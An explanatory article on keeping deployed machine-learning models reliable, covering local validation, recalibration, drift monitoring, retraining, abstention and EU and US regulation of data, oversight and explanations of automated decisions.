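Many developers now start with a network already trained on a huge and varied collection of data. According to *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025), image networks pretrained with CLIP, a method that uses pictures and their accompanying text, are among the most widely used because they generalise well. Pretraining can reduce the harm from covariate shift. For example, a network already trained on many drawings is less likely to fail when its inputs change from photographs to cartoons.

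The size of this benefit is uncertain because the pretraining data may include the test images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests this as a possible reason CLIP does so well on the standard tests, and describes those tests as too easy for such large models. A network may score highly because it was trained on similar pictures, even if it can't handle unfamiliar ones.

Pretraining also leaves large gaps in accuracy. Dong and colleagues studied action-recognition models that used networks pretrained on large collections of video and sound. After ordinary training on humans and animals, the models recognised 53.4% of cartoon characters' actions, compared with 88.5% for models trained on cartoons. The frozen encoders that Holzinger and Colletti tested on yearbook portraits also lost accuracy over time.

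Pretraining doesn't remove a shortcut from the data that developers use afterwards. The X-ray networks in Compton and colleagues' study had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and many of them still seemed to use the hospital to predict disease. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from their internal features, even for hospitals whose images the networks had never trained on. The same features predicted disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy. Pretraining may give a network better features for detecting disease, but if the hospital predicts the disease in the new data, ordinary training still rewards the network for using it.

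A language model's pretraining text is a source of dataset bias, and this is one reason a model uses an outdated name or gives an American answer to a question in French. A larger collection with the same mix of years and countries would probably contain the same imbalance.

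## What checks and legal duties apply once a system is in use?

Neither better data nor special training reliably prevents these errors, so the organisation that uses a system has to look for them. For example, a hospital might buy a sepsis-warning model that the developer has tested on other hospitals' patients. The hospital still needs to know whether the model works on its own patients, and whether it will still work next year.

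*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sequence of steps for validating medical AI. The developer validates the model on at least one outside group of patients and has it certified. Each hospital then tests the model on its own past records, and the developer adjusts it if necessary. They repeat the testing and adjustment for as long as the model is in use. The paper contrasts this approach with a single external validation and with models that learn continuously, but doesn't compare it with either in an experiment. Several of the researchers work for a medical device company.

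### Testing on local patients

A hospital doing external validation on its own records should use its own definition of sepsis and only scores from before doctors suspected it, since both choices greatly affected the results for Epic's model. Small hospitals may have too few cases to learn much. If 4% of 2,000 patients had sepsis, perhaps only eight of the 80 cases would be in people over 85, too few to show whether the model works for that group.

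Past records can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a database may list a blood test under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result arrived two hours later. Evaluating the model on these records would give it the result two hours too early.

A silent trial avoids this problem. The model runs on live data and a program records its outputs, but staff don't see them. The hospital later compares the outputs with what happened to the patients. Mass General Brigham tested its copy of Epic's second model this way. A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would receive on each shift.

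In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's outputs, so the trial measures how well the model predicts outcomes under existing care. It would not have exposed the asthma pattern, and it can't show how staff respond to alerts. The hospital can learn that only by letting some staff use the model, ideally in a trial that compares wards with and without it.

### Recalibration

A local test may show that a model ranks patients well but predicts their risks inaccurately. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing the ranking. In this invented example, a hospital groups 1,000 patients from a silent trial by their predicted risk.

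| Model's risk | Patients | Cases expected | Actual cases | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 700 | 140 | 41 | 6% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50% |

The model's risks imply 320 cases, but there were only 131. In every row, the actual odds are about a quarter of the predicted odds. For example, a risk of 80% means odds of 4, and the actual rate of 50% means odds of 1. The hospital can therefore correct future predictions with one rule:

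corrected odds = model's odds × 1/4

If staff examine everyone with a risk of at least 40%, they will now examine 100 of these patients instead of 300. The AUC stays the same because the patients are still in the same order.

A single multiplier works here because the disease is rarer at this hospital but otherwise looks the same, a change called label shift. When the errors are less regular, developers often use isotonic regression. It replaces each score with the disease rate observed among patients with similar scores, and ensures that a higher score never gives a lower estimated risk.

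Recalibration can't help patients whom the model ranks wrongly. Suppose the 700 patients in the first row include 20 asthmatics whose true risk is 40%. The correction lowers their stated risk from 20% to 6%, as it does for everyone in that row, which makes the predictions for these 20 less accurate.

### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

Operators can monitor a model by continually comparing its predictions with outcomes, but those outcomes may not be known for years. If a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and needs two years to see who defaults, it will have made 24,000 loans by the time it can judge the first month's predictions. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A useful medical alert can also look like a mistake if prompt treatment prevents the illness it predicted.

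A monitoring program can track the inputs instead, but many input changes are harmless. A new scanner might make every X-ray slightly brighter without causing errors. If every such change sets off an alarm, staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M to react only to changes that are likely to cause more mistakes. It makes use of the fact that many different models can fit the same training data. Their network learns a range of plausible settings for its last layer, so a program can produce many slightly different versions of the model without retraining it. The monitor works like this:

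1. Before the model goes into use, the program takes a batch of held-out cases and compares the main model's answers with those of each alternative version.
2. It records the highest rate of disagreement between the main model and any alternative, then repeats this for many batches to find out what is normal.
3. Once the model is in use, the program does the same with batches of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest rate is above a set limit, such as the level that only 10% of normal batches exceed.

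The rate for each alternative version is:

disagreement = cases where its answer differs from the main model's / cases in the batch

Suppose the limit is 25%. The new scanner produces 20 brighter X-rays, and no alternative disagrees with the main model on more than three of them. The highest disagreement rate is 15%, so there is no alarm. In another batch of 20, one alternative disagrees on eight, or 40%, which sets off the alarm. The idea is that the training data determined how to read the brighter X-rays but left the answers in the second batch uncertain.

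Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to make models less accurate. This table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, alongside the best result from seven other methods.

| Change | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | Best rival, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 98% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
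| Lymph node images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

D3M was reliable for the lymph node images but not for the heart patients. For the heart patients, its detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20 cases, and with 50 cases the rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. After training on records from before 2018, the model lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with its rivals. The researchers then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages. Accuracy clearly fell, and all the monitors detected the change. D3M's advantage in these tests was that it raised fewer false alarms when the change was harmless.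 It also doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which helps when those data are private.

D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, no monitor can detect the change without data on outcomes. D3M's versions of the model also share every layer except the last. If the shared layers have learned to recognise a hospital instead of a disease, all the versions may agree on the same wrong answer.

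### When to retrain

Hellmeier and colleagues recommend testing and adjusting a model again on a fixed schedule and in response to a monitor's alarm or a known event, such as a safety incident or a change in equipment or procedure. Clinicians are usually the first to know about such events. A hospital can stop using a model without the developer, but it usually needs the developer to retrain it. Hellmeier and colleagues report that at least one large academic hospital switched off its sepsis model when the COVID-19 pandemic changed how well it worked.

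Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for updating a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They used 1,347,681 American loans from 2007 to 2018, trained the first model on loans from before 2010, and tested each policy on loans from the next nine years. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

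Their triggered policy compares each year's applicants with those of recent years. It does nothing if the difference is small, recalibrates the model if the difference is moderate and the predicted risks have become inaccurate, and retrains the model if the difference is large.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average error in stated risks | Year-to-year change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
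| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

The year-to-year change is the average change in AUC plus the average change in the error of the stated risks, so a lower figure means steadier performance. The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It achieved about 62% of the improvement in AUC from retraining every year, at about a quarter of the cost. Recalibrating every year made the stated risks more accurate on average but less steady, probably because each correction also reflected the previous year's chance variations.

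The evidence for the triggered policy is weaker than it looks in the table. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds after seeing how the candidates performed over the same nine years, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. The differences in steadiness are small enough to be due to chance. One retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, so the reported 12 probably includes the initial training, which was not counted for the policy of never updating. Rahman and Tabassum also assume that each year's outcomes are known in time for the next update, although a loan made in December may default years later.

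Retraining can introduce new errors. Suppose a sepsis model's alerts lead nurses to treat patients early, and most of those patients recover. A new model trained on their records may learn that such patients are at low risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthmatics. Developers therefore need to record which patients had an alert and what staff did about it.

### Handing cases to a person

A system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person instead of answering. The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a model is at least 80% confident about 800 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 24 of these wrong. It would get 60 of the other 200 wrong. If a doctor reads those 200 and makes 20 mistakes, the total falls from 84 to 44. Hiding the model's guess from the doctor may help, since people tend to accept wrong suggestions.

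This rule fails when the model is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's target-recognition program was. If the program was 90% confident about every target, a rule that referred cases below 80% would have referred none.

Another rule is to refer cases that look unlike the training data. One way to find them is to measure how far a case's internal features are from those of the training cases. Nguyen and colleagues compared a monitor of this kind with D3M. When given batches of 50 of the newly collected photographs, this monitor raised an alarm only 4% of the time, even though the model was less accurate on those photographs. Recognising a single unfamiliar photograph is likely to be harder still.

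Neither rule would have protected asthmatics with pneumonia, because a model could make a high-confidence prediction for a new asthmatic patient who closely resembled those in its training data. Abstention works best when the model's errors come from unusual or difficult cases. To protect patients like the asthmatics, someone has to know about the problem and write a rule that refers them.

### European rules on data and oversight

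The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as hiring or assessing credit. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

The European Union postponed many of these duties in a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the 2027 date applies to credit assessment and the later date applies to AI in medical devices.

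| Article | Duty | Problem it mainly addresses | Start for Annex III uses | Start for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use suitable data | Dataset bias | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Tell deployers how to interpret and use the system | Both | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Let people oversee and stop the system | Opacity | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Explain individual decisions | Opacity | 2 August 2026, at least formally | Not covered |

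Under *Article 10* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, data must suit the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Training and test data must also be sufficiently representative, and providers must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that trained a pregnancy model on Asian data would have to consider whether those data suit clinics in Portugal.

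Article 10(4) doesn't mention time, though "contextual" could be read to include it. Article 72 deals with drift more directly, by making providers collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance on this monitoring by September 2027.

The Act also exempts many older systems. A provider that puts a system on the market before the new duties start can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption therefore covers models that stay the same while the world changes, which are the ones most exposed to drift. It may also discourage providers from retraining old models, if retraining could count as a significant change.

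The amendment also makes dataset bias easier to find. A bank can't check whether its model works equally well for different ethnic groups unless it knows which applicants belong to them, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, subject to safeguards. It permits these checks but doesn't require them for systems that aren't high-risk.

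*Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. These details can help with dataset bias as well as opacity. For example, a hospital might learn that nobody has tested the model on images from the hospital's type of scanner.

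Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors trained in AI still did worse after receiving flawed advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the circumstances of its use cause this bias. For instance, a reviewer with two minutes per case may have little choice but to trust the model.

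### American rules on updates

In the United States, the developer of a medical device can get permission for future updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans.

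For example, a plan might allow a developer to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners if the new version misses no more cases of pneumonia than the old one on a specified test. The developer would need a new application to use the model for a different disease. The plan can also allow separate adjustments for individual hospitals. This makes it easier to correct dataset bias. However, developers don't have to submit a plan, and the plan doesn't make the model easier to understand.

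An older American rule, Regulation B, deals with the age of training data. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and lets lenders use an applicant's age in a credit score only if the scoring system meets certain statistical standards. The data must come from people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must periodically check the system and adjust it to keep it predictive. A lender that gets such a system from someone else must also validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them.

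### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most Annex III uses if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. A patient can't use it to ask about a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

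Article 86 formally began to apply in August 2026 because the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it. But its right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are. People may therefore be unable to rely on the right until December 2027. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

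The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about the logic of certain decisions made entirely by computer. Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data.

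The court said a complicated formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result, for example that a higher income would have led to approval. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the customer can see.

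In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

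The commentary allows several ways of choosing the main reasons, and they can give different answers. One compares an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, and another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for existing debts, people who only just qualified average 30 and 25, and all applicants average 35 and 18. Compared with people who only just qualified, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 15 short on debts, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 15 short on income and 8 short on debts, so income is the main reason. SHAP scores depend on the comparison group in the same way.

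Under both the European ruling and the American rule, an explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a plausible account is not enough. A lender can check an explanation directly if its model is readable, but with an opaque model it needs to test whether changing the stated factor changes the decision.

Even a faithful explanation may not reveal dataset bias to the person who receives it. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a recent change of job counted against them. The applicant can correct a mistake in their employment record, but can't tell whether the model penalizes job changes because its training data came from a recession that has since ended. Finding that out requires the lender's data on many borrowers from different years.
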